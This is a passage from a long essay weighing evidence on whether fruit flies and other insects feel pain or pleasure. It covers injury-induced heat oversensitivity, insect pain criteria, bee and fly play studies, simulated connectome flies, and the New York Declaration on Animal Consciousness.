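For the first two days, the injured flies responded to heat as healthy flies do. By day 5 they were jumping at 38°C. The effect peaked on day 7 and was still present after three weeks. The injured flies walked at the same speed as healthy flies and didn't jump more at 42°C, so they weren't just more active. In people, pain from something that normally doesn't hurt is called allodynia. Khuong and colleagues also use the word for flies, although there it can refer only to the escape response.

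The stump's remaining nociceptors, the neurons that detect harmful stimuli, withered over the same week, and stimulating the stump electrically had no effect, so the oversensitivity did not come from there. The team then stimulated the uninjured middle leg on the other side and recorded from a flight muscle at the end of the escape circuit. A week after the amputation, the signal reached the muscle 0.2 ms sooner and lasted 0.2 ms longer than in intact flies. The change therefore had to lie somewhere between the healthy leg and the muscle.

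Khuong and colleagues traced it to the ventral nerve cord. Some neurons there release GABA, a transmitter that inhibits other neurons and normally holds back signals from the nociceptors. In the middle section of the cord, GABA had fallen by about 40% on both sides. The neighboring sections had lost less, and the brain had lost none. The team proposes this sequence:

1. Injured nociceptors release too much acetylcholine, which overexcites the GABA neurons.
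2. The GABA neurons produce a protein called Twist, which leads to the activation of caspases, enzymes that break down a cell from within.
3. Many GABA neurons die, so signals from the remaining nociceptors meet less inhibition.
4. Mild heat now triggers an escape.

When the researchers blocked caspases only in the GABA neurons, the neurons survived and the amputated flies did not become oversensitive. When they reduced GABA receptors in the nociceptors of uninjured flies, the flies began jumping at 38°C. These experiments strongly support the last two steps. The first step is less certain. Khuong and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite leg may simply work harder after the amputation, and that this extra activity may kill the cells.

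A later paper, *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, adapts the same method and again reports that amputated flies become oversensitive to 38°C, though not on the first day. It also finds that this oversensitivity requires calcium to enter astrocytes, a type of support cell in the nervous system.

### More than a reflex, less than felt pain

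A fly that lost a leg a week ago jumps off a harmless surface. A reflex would explain why a fly jumps off a hot surface, but it wouldn't explain this response. The injury puts the fly into a different state, which takes days to develop, lasts for weeks and affects signals from its uninjured legs.

The escape signal also seems to pass through the brain. When Khuong and colleagues removed a fly's head, stimulating its leg no longer activated the escape muscle. But in other experiments headless flies have still jumped away from extreme heat, so the brain may not be necessary for every escape.

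But the oversensitivity can be explained without any feeling. Cells die in the nerve cord, and signals then get through more easily. The mammalian spinal cord can also lose inhibition after a nerve injury, and we know this goes with pain in people because patients report it. The spinal cord can't produce the pain alone, though. Adamo (2019) points out in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* that people with a completely severed spinal cord still flex the ankle when the foot receives a shock, without feeling it. In mammals the brain can strengthen or weaken this kind of sensitization, but *Descending control of nociception in insects?* describes the brain's influence on it in insects as unknown.

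The hot plate test also measures only what flies do on a warm surface. People with neuropathic pain, which follows nerve damage, can hurt when nothing is touching them. We can't tell from the jumps whether an amputated fly feels anything while it stands on a cool surface.

Khuong and colleagues suggest that the change evolved because it protects injured animals. They cite work on squid, which become quicker to escape from predators after an injury. A jumpier fly would get that benefit whether or not it felt anything. The experiment should still somewhat raise an observer's estimate of the probability that flies feel pain, though a large increase would be hard to defend. A lasting change of state is more likely in an animal that feels pain than in one that has only reflexes.

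### The eight criteria

One experiment can't settle much, so a team led by Jonathan Birch drew up a list of eight criteria in 2021 for a review of crabs, octopuses and their relatives. The UK government relied on that review when it included those animals in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, give the criteria in full. In brief:

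1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of its brain can combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception.** Neural pathways connect the nociceptors to those parts.
4. **Analgesia.** The animal's own transmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and antidepressants, change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they relieved pain or distress.
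5. **Motivational trade-offs.** It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain puts both on a common scale.
6. **Flexible self-protection.** It tends or guards an injury in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns about harm in ways that go beyond linking one cue to a harm that overlaps with it in time.
8. **Analgesia preference.** When injured, it seeks out a painkiller, or a place where it can get one.

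Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the list to six orders of insects, using more than 300 studies:

| Order | Criteria met by adults | Criteria met by juveniles |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | 3–4 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | 3–4 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | Fewer than 3 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3–4 | 3–4, in the last stage only |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3–4 | Fewer than 3 |
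| Beetles | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 3 |

In this framework, meeting six criteria counts as "strong evidence" for pain, and meeting three or four counts as "substantial evidence". Crabs and lobsters, which UK law now protects, met five in the 2021 review.

The two criteria that adult flies don't meet are probably the sixth and the eighth. The usual examples of insects tending wounds come from other orders, and there is practically no data on whether any insect seeks out painkillers when injured. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that flies or any other insects had failed any criterion, but they also found that nobody had studied many of the criteria properly.

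The scores therefore depend heavily on how much researchers have studied each animal. Flies and cockroaches scored highest, and both groups include species that laboratories have studied for decades. The table doesn't show that a fly is more likely to feel pain than a bee. One reader of the review's summary complained that its color-coded tables mostly showed how much good research existed. Meghan Barrett, an insect physiologist who cowrote the review and also works with Rethink Priorities, replied that the colors show how confident the reviewers are in each verdict, pass or fail. Well-studied rocks, for example, would get eight confident fails. She also doubted that every insect would pass every test if researchers ran them all.

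Another weakness of the total is that the criteria overlap. An animal with pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions must have both, so any animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. Three of a fly's six points therefore come from one finding about its anatomy. Barrett gives some criteria more weight than others, especially the two about integration in the brain and the one about trade-offs.

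### What flies have shown and what other insects have

Arguments about fly pain often rely on evidence from bees, crickets and caterpillars. Using some of this evidence is reasonable, since all insects have mushroom bodies and a central complex. But bees and flies have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years, so a behavior found in one may not occur in the other.

Flies meet the first three criteria. They have nociceptors for heat, cold, chemicals and mechanical damage, and an electric shock to the body activates neurons in both the mushroom body and the fan-shaped body, part of the central complex. Much of the detailed work on fly nociception concerns larvae, which are legless and roll over when a hot probe touches them. Like adults, larvae become more sensitive after an injury, but only briefly. According to *The Genetics of Neuropathic Pain from Model Organisms to Clinical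 Application*, this is why researchers turned to adults to study lasting effects.

Flies also learn to avoid an odor after it has been paired with a shock just once, and they still avoid it a day later. That alone wouldn't satisfy the seventh criterion, because the odor and the shock overlap. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that flies can also learn when there is a gap between the cue and the harm. This learning, called trace conditioning, requires the fly to keep some memory of the cue until the harm arrives.

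There is also direct evidence of trade-offs. Flies will cross an electrified barrier at a higher voltage to reach alcohol than to reach sugar, according to Rowe's *Research Summary*, a digest of a paper by Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer. Hungry flies are less likely than fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. This difference disappears in flies without heads, which suggests that the brain makes the adjustment.

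The evidence from drugs is weaker. Crump and colleagues mention γ-oryzanol, which reduces anxiety in vertebrates and makes flies avoid light less, but they say this isn't direct evidence of pain. Khuong's work on GABA is more relevant because it identifies a transmitter that controls how strongly flies respond to heat.

The evidence for wound care comes from other insects. Injured crickets may stop feeding and mating to groom the wound, and tobacco hornworm caterpillars tend the exact site of an injury. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, a 2024 paper by Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, describes bees grooming an antenna after a hot probe touched it. Flies groom constantly and have a well-mapped circuit for cleaning their antennae, so a similar experiment on flies seems feasible. Until someone reports one, this part of the case for fly pain is extrapolated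 from other insects.

### Bees that weigh heat against sugar

In the best-known trade-off experiment, reported in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 bumblebees forage one at a time among four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different color and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each bee first foraged with all four feeders at room temperature. Then the team raised the temperature of the constant 40% feeders to 55°C and let the bee forage again.

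When all four feeders held 40% sugar, bees made half of their feeding visits to the heatable feeders when these were cool, and about 30% when they were hot. So the bees disliked the heat, but the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the less they avoided the hot ones.

A simple model shows what it means to put sugar and heat on a common scale. Let $\Delta s$ be the extra sugar in the hot feeder, $a$ the value of each unit of sugar and $h$ the cost of the heat. The probability that a bee chooses the hot feeder could then be

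$$P(\text{hot}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\Delta s - h)}}$$

With equal sugar, $\Delta s$ is zero, and the observed 30% gives $h \approx 0.85$. Suppose that 10 extra percentage points of sugar are also worth 0.85 (an invented figure). A bee would then choose a hot 40% feeder and a cool 30% one equally often. If the cool feeder held only 10%, the bee would choose the hot one about 85% of the time. Crump and colleagues suggest that in people, feelings of pleasure and pain plausibly serve as this common currency. Perhaps they do in bees too, but the formula doesn't require the bee to feel $h$.

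The bees in this experiment chose feeders from memory. A bee can't detect unscented sugar until she tastes it. On their first trip, bees landed on a feeder and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times. By the last trip this had dropped to 1.09, so they had evidently learned which colors or positions to go for. A reflex in the leg or mouthparts couldn't produce a choice made before the bee touches the feeder.

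The statistical evidence is weaker than the idea behind the experiment. The key comparison tested whether the alternative's sugar content mattered more when the 40% feeders were hot. It used 32 bees and gave a p-value of 0.039. The cool round also always came first, so bees whose alternative was 10% sugar had good reason to learn the color of the 40% feeders thoroughly before those feeders were heated. Some of their later tolerance for heat may have been habit. Gibbons and colleagues call the result consistent with a capacity for pain but not proof of it, which seems right.

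### Insects that walk on damaged legs

Craig Eisemann and his coauthors made the classic case against insect pain in 1984. They wrote that they knew of no insect "showing protective behavior towards injured body parts", such as by limping after a leg injury (quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?*). They described insects that walked normally on a crushed leg and male mantises that kept mating while the female ate them. They also argued that insects lacked nociceptors, had brains too simple for pain and behaved too rigidly to benefit from it.

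Some of this is now known to be wrong. Insects have nociceptors, and several species tend their wounds. Barrett and Fischer add that the observations of badly injured insects behaving normally were anecdotes, and that some of the stranger behaviors may be rare. In one count, for instance, only 0.63% of severely injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat their own wounds. Crump and colleagues note that nobody measured how much force insects put on their damaged legs. They also point out that injured soldiers sometimes fight on, so an animal that can feel pain may show no sign of it at a particular moment.

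The comparison with soldiers is fair but easy to overuse. If a limp would be evidence that an insect feels pain, the lack of a limp must be evidence against it, at least a little. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that insects feel pain, and that 30% of insects with a crushed leg would limp if they could feel pain and 10% if they couldn't. Seeing no limp would lower the observer's estimate to about 16%. Eisemann's observations are therefore some evidence against insect pain, but not nearly enough to rule it out. An insect's hard outer skeleton may also make limping less useful than it is to a dog, which would lower the 30% figure and weaken the evidence further.

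Tests on a hot plate showed that losing a leg affected Khuong's flies, even though they still walked as fast as intact flies. Someone who had only watched them walk might have agreed with Eisemann that the injury made no difference.

### Adamo's missing pain network

Adamo's argument is harder to answer because she accepts that insect behavior goes well beyond reflexes. She reviews studies of patients with electrodes in their brains. Regions that process harmful stimuli became active more than 120 ms before the patients could signal that they felt anything. She concludes that this early activity isn't painful, and that pain follows when a wider network combines the sensation with emotion, memory and other information.

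Adamo doubts that insects have anything comparable. Signals about harm reach both the mushroom body and the central complex, but she found little sign that the two regions share much of what they compute. Each has few output neurons, and she reported no direct connections between the two regions.

That last detail is now out of date, because the connectome that Hulse and colleagues analyzed in 2021 shows mushroom body output neurons contacting the fan-shaped body directly. This weakens the part of Adamo's argument that relied on the fly's wiring, but it doesn't refute her. A few direct connections are far from a network that unites sensation, emotion and memory. She had also allowed for indirect links, and for a brain region between the two structures that might do more than anyone had noticed. Researchers could now test the rest of her argument against a complete map.

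Adamo also argues that feeling pain would take extra neurons, which use a lot of energy. Even 100 more would add 0.1% to a brain of about 100,000. Evolution should favor an insect that produces the same behavior with less energy, and she thinks this is possible because robots can behave in similar ways without feeling anything.

This argument assumes that a brain adds feeling after it has worked out what to do. Klein and Barron would deny that, since on their view experience comes with a model that the insect needs anyway to choose well. Adamo argues that sharing neurons with other tasks would reduce the resources pain requires but not eliminate them. But a small demand for resources is a weak objection to insect pain if nobody knows how large the benefit is.

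Adamo's most useful example is a cockroach leg. Animals that receive shocks they can't escape often become worse at learning to avoid later shocks that they could escape. In dogs, psychologists call this learned helplessness and have used it as a model of depression. Flies show a version of it, and so does a cockroach leg connected only to its local ganglion, a cluster of about 1,000 neurons. Adamo argues that either the leg can be depressed or the behavior doesn't require any feeling. Most people will choose the second option, and should then be slower to conclude that a fly feels despair because it has stopped trying to escape.

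Adamo concludes that insect pain is unlikely, but not impossible. She admits that using the human brain as the standard makes every other brain look deficient, and that insects might have a more modest kind of pain, probably without distress or sadness. Even this kind of pain would matter a great deal for the question of fly sentience, because it would still feel unpleasant.

One experiment cited against insect pain is probably weak evidence either way. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* reports that injured bees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. Insects lack the opioid receptors that morphine acts on in mammals, so the drug may never have offered any relief. A better test would offer a drug that strengthens GABA's effects to the amputee flies, whose oversensitivity lasts for weeks and has a known cause. If injured flies came to prefer food containing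 the drug and intact flies didn't, it would be much harder to explain their behavior as a lowered threshold for jumping.

### The criteria applied to a simulated fly

A model built from today's connectomes could plausibly meet the first three criteria, at least in theory. Any model of the whole brain contains the mushroom body and the central complex. One that includes the nerve cord also contains the axons that carry signals from the legs.

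So far, none of the simulated flies described in earlier sections receives heat or injury through nociceptors, and Doomfly's punishment signal bypasses the senses. A modeler who could identify the nociceptors among the leg's sensory axons could make them fire whenever a virtual floor reached 42°C, then check whether the activity reached the mushroom body in the measured wiring but not in a rewired control. Such a result would also be evidence about the third criterion in living flies.

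Minnick's adjusted network comes close to meeting the seventh criterion but doesn't meet it. The network learned to avoid an odor, but the reinforcement was on while the fly was smelling it, which is the simple kind of learning that the criterion excludes. It would probably fail at trace conditioning, in which the punishment comes a few seconds after the odor. The model's record of which cells fired recently shrinks by about a quarter every 50 ms, so only about 1% is left after 0.8 seconds. Unless the cells kept firing by themselves, almost none of the record would remain when the punishment came.

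A trade-off requires at least two things to weigh and a common scale inside the network for comparing them, which simulated flies with little or no hunger lack. A programmer could add a hunger variable and subtract heat from sugar, but then the program would be making the trade-off, much as the steering formula supplies the direction of the odor in Minnick's model. Meeting the criterion would be evidence about real flies only if the simulated neurons did the weighing themselves.

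Simulated flies are further from meeting the criteria of self-protection and analgesia preference. Eon's fly directs its grooming at a particular place on its body, but only to remove dust, and none of the simulated bodies has a wound. The fly would have no lasting discomfort for a virtual painkiller to relieve, so it would have no reason to want one. Modelers could imitate a drug by weakening or strengthening inhibition, which is relevant to the fourth criterion, but they would have to decide for themselves what the drug does to each cell.

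The effect that Khuong and colleagues found is the clearest example of what these simulations lack. Removing a simulated fly's leg deprives the network of some inputs, but no cell dies and no connection in the nerve cord changes strength, so the effect would not develop over the following week.

A modeler could still imitate the damage, without simulating the injury itself, by deleting 40% of the GABA neurons in the middle section of the cord. They could then test whether weaker signals from the remaining legs set off an escape. The modeler would first have to add the giant fiber's missing electrical synapses and enough background activity for the GABA neurons to fire at all. If the virtual fly escaped more readily after the deletion, and one with scrambled wiring didn't, the connectome would help to explain why losing those cells makes a real fly quicker to escape.

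## Bees that roll balls and flies that ride a carousel

The evidence from injured insects concerns bad feelings, but a fly that never felt pain would still be sentient in the narrow sense if anything felt good to it. Some biologists look for good feelings by studying play, because an animal that keeps doing something useless may be doing it for enjoyment.

### Bumblebees and wooden balls

The best-known study, which the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness later cited, began with a chance observation. Researchers were training bumblebees to roll balls for a reward when they noticed that the bees also rolled balls lying in the tunnel to their food, though there was room to walk around them. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was play.

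The researchers connected a nest to a feeding area by a clear path, with nine loose wooden balls on one side and nine balls fixed to the floor on the other. A bee could walk straight to the sugar and pollen without touching any of them. To exclude accidental bumps, the researchers counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds.

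Over 18 days, with three hours of access a day, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times. Some did it only once, and one did it 117 times. Rolling never produced food, yet 37 of the bees rolled balls again on at least one more day after they had fed. Before its first roll, the average bee entered the area with loose balls about as often as the area with fixed balls. Afterwards it entered the loose-ball area 33 times and the fixed-ball area 21 times.

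Bees rolled most when they were three to seven days out of the cocoon. This might only have been because balls were new to them at that age, so the team gave balls to a second set of bees, 13 of them at most three days old and 33 at least ten days old. The young bees averaged 11 rolls and the older ones 4. Males' rolls lasted 4.8 seconds on average, and females' lasted 1.7. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that the males had more free time, since they don't gather food for the colony and there were no young queens to mate with.

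The last experiment tested whether rolling was rewarding in itself. For two days, 42 female bees walked to their food through a colored chamber. The team swapped the chamber between blue and yellow every 20 minutes, and only the chamber of one color contained balls. Each bee then chose between the two chambers, both empty, with baffles hiding the inside.

The bees strongly favored yellow overall, but the balls shifted their choices. Based on the published estimate, the odds of choosing yellow were about 5.5 times as high for bees that had met the balls in the yellow chamber as for bees that had met them in the blue one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 24, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The chamber without balls was empty, so the bees may have liked a place with objects in it more than they liked rolling. The comparison with fixed balls in the first experiment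 makes this less likely.

### Flies on a spinning disk

The fly study began with a duck that Wolf Huetteroth saw repeatedly float down a fast river and fly back upstream, as the journalist Christie Wilcox recounts in a 2023 story for *Science*. Years later, as a neurobiologist, he helped build a carousel for fruit flies, though he didn't expect them to use it.

Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, report that some flies showed play-like behavior. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), each fly lived alone under a small glass dome with food, water, open space and a disk. The disk spun constantly for 95 flies and stayed still for another 95. The dome was only about a centimeter high, according to Leipzig University (2025), so the flies couldn't fly onto the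 disk. The team filmed each fly for 3 to 14 days.

Many flies avoided the spinning disk, while others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. Wilcox, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that most flies fell in between and that some spent 5% or more of their time on the disk, or over an hour a day.

The team could tell whether a fly had walked onto the disk or made an uncoordinated jump onto it. The jumps came mainly from flies that otherwise avoided the carousel. In another test, two disks took turns spinning for five minutes each, and some flies went back and forth to whichever was moving, which a preference for one location would not explain.

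### Whether this counts as play

Both teams used five criteria that derive from work by Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist who studies animal play:

| Criterion | Bees | Flies |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate use | Rolling brought no food, shelter or mates | Food and water were available off the disk |
| Voluntary and rewarding | Bees could avoid the balls, and later chose the color linked to them | Some flies walked onto the disk and followed the spinning |
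| Unlike useful behavior in form | No feeding, mating or stinging movements | Riding a turning floor is not typical fly behavior |
| Repeated but not stereotyped | Rolls varied in length and direction | Visits recurred, and each fly used the disk in its own way |
| Free from stress | Constant food, no handling, nestmates nearby | Food and water, but each fly lived alone |

The bees meet the criteria more convincingly than the flies. The main sign that the flies find the ride rewarding is that they return to it, whereas the bees also passed a separate test with the balls gone. The third criterion is hard to apply to the carousel, because a fly can ride it without making any particular movement to compare with feeding or courtship.

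Stress is a more serious worry. This criterion is meant to exclude behavior like the pacing of caged bears. Galpayage Dona and colleagues avoided isolating their bees because isolation can be stressful, while each fly spent days alone in a nearly bare dome. Fruit flies don't live in colonies, so being alone may matter less to them. Even for the bees, the team couldn't rule out that they rolled balls because the laboratory offered too little else to do.

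### What else the insects might be doing

Some other explanations for the bees' ball rolling are easy to test. If they had been looking for food, they should have probed the balls with their mouthparts and quickly lost interest, but none probed the balls, and their interest grew for several days. They were not clearing clutter either, since they rolled balls in all directions and often kept going after reaching a wall. Males touched the loose balls 528 times, but the team saw them try to mate only with females, 16 times in the whole experiment.

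Exploration is harder to exclude, because an animal can explore an object without expecting food from it. Pattison's *Fly ball!* describes how a Harvard team found something like exploration in flies. The team steered 48 males toward small plastic balls by projecting a rotating pinwheel pattern that made each fly turn. Over nearly 30,000 encounters, the flies grabbed the balls, walked on them and threw them. They came to prefer balls that didn't move, the opposite of the bees' preference. Silencing one type of neuron in the central complex weakened the flies' preference.

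The Harvard researchers think the flies were learning the balls' physical properties. If so, an insect can handle an object repeatedly, in ways that look playful on video, because it is learning about it. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, noted that the flies had mostly ignored the ball for the first few hours, and asked whether their later interest came from familiarity or a change in motivation. These flies are weaker candidates for play in any case, since the pinwheel steered them to the ball.

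Play might also be practice. Bumblebees have to learn to handle flowers, and they roll balls most at about the age when their mushroom bodies are changing most. But they didn't get faster at rolling with experience. A better test would be whether bees that had rolled balls were better at handling flowers later, which Galpayage Dona and colleagues leave to future research. For flies, Leipzig University's *voluntary passive movement and its ethological relevance* describes a plan to test whether males with access to a carousel do better at competitive courtship. Even if play is practice, young animals might still enjoy it, since enjoyment could be what gets them to practice.

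Triphan and colleagues instead favor the explanation that the flies are stimulating their own movement sensors. A ride is an unusual case of the reafference problem, because the movement comes from outside but the fly chooses when to start it. The researchers propose that riding helps the brain improve its internal model of the body.

Research on how flies sense their legs gives this some support. Neuroscience News' *Neural Control of Balance and Motion Revealed* reports that certain neurons that sense leg motion go quiet when a fly moves its own legs but stay active when something else moves them. A ride could therefore produce signals that walking suppresses. Still, a fly standing on a disk may feel a sideways pull without its legs moving much, and the experiments don't show that riders gain better control of their bodies.

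There is a duller possibility. Suppose a fly freezes when the floor moves and wanders when it doesn't. If $T_{\text{on}}$ is the average length of a visit and $T_{\text{off}}$ the average gap between visits, the fraction of time it spends on the disk is

$$f = \frac{T_{\text{on}}}{T_{\text{on}} + T_{\text{off}}}$$

With one-minute visits and 38-minute gaps, $f$ is about 2.6%. If freezing doubles the length of the visits, $f$ rises to 5% even though the fly never sought out the disk. With two disks, such a fly would wander off the one that had stopped and freeze on the other, which would look rather like following. A fly that seeks the ride should also have shorter gaps between visits. Huetteroth observed that flies almost always either step onto the carousel or turn around. This suggests that they choose before the ride starts, which is evidence against freezing as the full explanation.

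Flies aren't drawn to moving things in general, either. In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, flies spent less time near a moving metal stir bar than near a still one. The bar was about ten times as long as a fly, so it may have frightened them in a way that a disk in the floor doesn't.

### From reward to pleasure

Psychologists call something rewarding if an animal will work for it, repeat it or choose a cue that goes with it. Pleasure is a feeling, which an insect could presumably lack even if it learned to choose yellow. Galpayage Dona and colleagues infer pleasure from reward when they suggest that ball rolling has "actual hedonic value" for bees. This is the weakest step in the argument, and inferring pain from learned avoidance has the same gap.

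Calling the behavior play doesn't settle whether bees feel pleasure. If "play" implies pleasure, a bee could meet all five behavioral criteria without playing, and if it doesn't, a bee could play and feel nothing.

The remaining argument is an analogy with mammals, in which play seems to accompany positive feelings. The analogy has some force, especially since the bees' ball rolling rose and fell with age, much as play does in many young mammals. But an urge to seek stimulation would have the same benefits with or without enjoyment, so play is probably only somewhat more likely in a sentient insect than in an insentient one.

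The scientists differ on how much feeling to attribute to the insects. The bee study's first author said in Queen Mary University of London's *first ever study shows bumble bees play* that bees "may actually experience" some rudimentary positive emotions. She was more careful about the flies, telling Wilcox that they met all the criteria for play but that whether they had fun was "the next question". Huetteroth also hesitated to call it fun, while Burghardt thought the flies could be feeling something like what people feel on a roller coaster.

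Further experiments could strengthen the case somewhat. Researchers could test whether flies that seek the carousel will cross an unpleasantly warm floor to reach it, and whether they stop riding after mild stress, since rodents and macaques play less when stressed. They could also repeat the bees' color test with rides in place of balls.

### A simulated fly on the carousel

A programmer could easily train a virtual fly to return to a spinning disk. If a controller like flybody's earned a point for every second on the disk, then after enough training it would keep riding and follow whichever disk was turning. This preference would come from the scoring rule, which the programmer wrote because real flies behave this way. It would therefore be no evidence of pleasure, and the same is true of any marker that someone trains into a model.

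It would be far more interesting if an untrained connectome kept returning to the disk when nothing in the program favored it. The model by Minnick and colleagues is the closest candidate, but it would first need working movement sensors to detect that a virtual disk was carrying its body.

It would also need drives, because play is behavior with no immediate use, and that definition means little for a fly with no needs. Eon's fly heads for food whenever it isn't eating or grooming, so it has no equivalent of the male bees' free time. In a better model, hunger and tiredness would rise and fall, and the network would produce other behavior when both were low.

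The split between seekers and avoiders is another difficulty, because simulated flies built from one connectome are all copies of one animal. The 20 flies in Minnick's navigation test differed only in their random inputs. Some copies might ride more than others by luck, but if they all started again with new random inputs, those copies would be no more likely to ride than the others.

Living flies have longer-lasting habits. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks (2025)* reports that individual flies keep walking in their own preferred direction relative to a visual cue, and return to it after 12 hours in darkness. *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that some individual differences in visual attention also lasted over two days of testing.

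A model based on a single connectome might represent a fly that would have avoided the carousel. Nobody tested the FlyWire or BANC fly on a carousel before slicing her nervous system. Both flies were also female, whereas Wilcox describes the carousel flies as male.

Finally, the simulated fly would need some memory of past rides. Without it, the fly could land on the disk repeatedly but never return because of an earlier visit. Real flies can remember a useful place. In an experiment shown in Zuker Lab's video *Place learning in the thermal-visual arena*, flies learned to use the surrounding scenery to find a single cool tile, and they took more direct paths to it over repeated trials. Minnick's model learns only from punishment, which a switch outside the network turns on. For a ride to become rewarding on its own, the spinning would have to activate reward neurons through the measured wiring.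 If a programmer linked the disk to those neurons by hand, the preference would again come from the programmer.

If someone supplied all of this and the simulated fly did return, it should still ignore a stationary disk, and a rewired control should show no preference. The most useful test would be to switch off the fly's movement sensors. If it then lost interest, that would support Triphan and colleagues' idea about self-stimulation. Biologists could check by silencing the matching neurons in living flies. They would then know much more about why flies ride carousels, but not whether flies enjoy the ride or only have an urge to take it, since either could produce this behavior.

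## The New York Declaration and how probable fly sentience is

None of the experiments on injured or playful insects settles whether a fly feels anything. In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued a short statement on how far the evidence about animals had got, and they included insects in it. Andrews, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, make three claims:

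1. There is "strong scientific support for attributions of conscious experience" to mammals and birds.
2. The evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives.
3. Where such a possibility exists, it is "irresponsible to ignore that possibility" in decisions that affect the animal.

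The New York Declaration makes a much weaker claim about flies than about mice. Its signatories agree that science supports attributing experience to mice, but for flies they agree only that the evidence makes experience a serious possibility.

Three philosophers organized the Declaration: Kristin Andrews of York University in Ontario, Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics and Jeff Sebo of New York University. They worked out the text with 39 scholars and presented it at a conference in New York on April 19. The early signatories include the bee researchers Andrew Barron, Lars Chittka and Martin Giurfa and the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen. Their signatures add little to the evidence in their own published work, since one would expect them to find it persuasive.

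The list has since grown to 570 names. The organizers invited anyone with an advanced degree or other relevant expertise to sign, and the signatories now include a retired physicist, a school social worker and the head of research at an investment firm. Nobody knows how many qualified people read the text and decided not to sign, so the total doesn't measure what share of experts agree with it.

The Declaration covers only animals, so someone could sign it and still be certain that no virtual fly feels anything. It doesn't mention simulated brains or, as Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) notes, artificial intelligence. Sebo told the magazine that current AI systems are very unlikely to be conscious, though his work on animals made him cautious about the topic.

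### Two papers about sleeping flies

Andrews, Birch, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, describe ten findings that they think changed the field. Two concern insects, one about bumblebees that rolled balls and the other about sleep in fruit flies. The reference list contains six papers on insects, four about bees and two about flies.

Both fly papers are about sleep. In one, researchers induced two kinds of sleep in flies. During quiet sleep the brain's activity drops considerably, while during active sleep it continues although the fly doesn't move. The researchers suggested that quiet sleep slows metabolism and regulates stress, and that active sleep supports cognition. The other paper found that isolation disrupts flies' sleep. (That is a small mark against the carousel study, which kept each fly alone.)

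This is thin evidence of experience. People often dream during a phase of sleep in which the brain is active, so a fly in active sleep might have something like a dream, but active sleep could also support cognition without dreams. The document leaves out studies that seem more relevant to whether flies feel, such as those in which flies became oversensitive to heat after an amputation or crossed an electrified barrier to reach alcohol. The case for fly sentience is therefore somewhat stronger than the document suggests.

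An earlier version of the document included a promise of a detailed scientific appendix, but that promise was gone from the page by January 2026. Critics therefore have only ten short summaries to assess.

### What a signatory accepts

"Realistic possibility" has to mean that some evidence supports the idea, not just that nobody can rule it out. Nobody can rule out that a pebble feels, but no experiment suggests that it does. The background document compares markers of consciousness to symptoms of a disease, which make the disease more likely without proving that the patient has it.

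A signatory doesn't have to think that flies probably feel. In her post *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews writes that the group concluded that research on insects is warranted and that people who work with them should take precautions, but did not conclude that insects are obviously conscious.

The second claim could therefore be true even if flies feel nothing, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't mistaken if the day stays dry. The evidence available in 2024 could have made fly experience a realistic possibility even if a better theory later shows that flies have none.

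There is a gap between the second claim and the third. The second concerns any experience at all, but the third concerns welfare, which depends on experiences that feel good or bad. The two probabilities are related as follows:

$$P(\text{feels good or bad}) = P(\text{experiences anything}) \times P(\text{feels good or bad} \mid \text{experiences anything})$$

To use invented numbers, if someone gives flies a 20% chance of having any experience and thinks that half of all animals with experience can feel good or bad, they would give flies a 10% chance of being able to suffer or enjoy anything. The Declaration doesn't separate the question of whether an animal has experience from whether it can feel good or bad, and most news coverage doesn't either.

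The third claim requires people to consider the risk but leaves the decision to them. According to the background document, the Declaration makes no policy recommendations, and its signatories hold a wide range of moral and legal views. The document itself goes a little further and urges policymakers to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks to all vertebrates and many invertebrates. One laboratory could respond by anesthetizing flies before surgery, while another could weigh the risk, decide that its experiment is worth it and change nothing. Even weighing the risk would be new in many places. Matilda Gibbons, who led the bumblebee study on heat and sugar, told Quanta Magazine that researchers consider the welfare of laboratory mice but never that of insects.

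### Is the wording too weak to dispute?

The Declaration gives no number for "realistic", so someone who puts the probability of fly sentience at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it. Even Adamo, who thinks insect pain is unlikely but not impossible, might be able to sign it. This makes it hard to tell what the signatories agree on.

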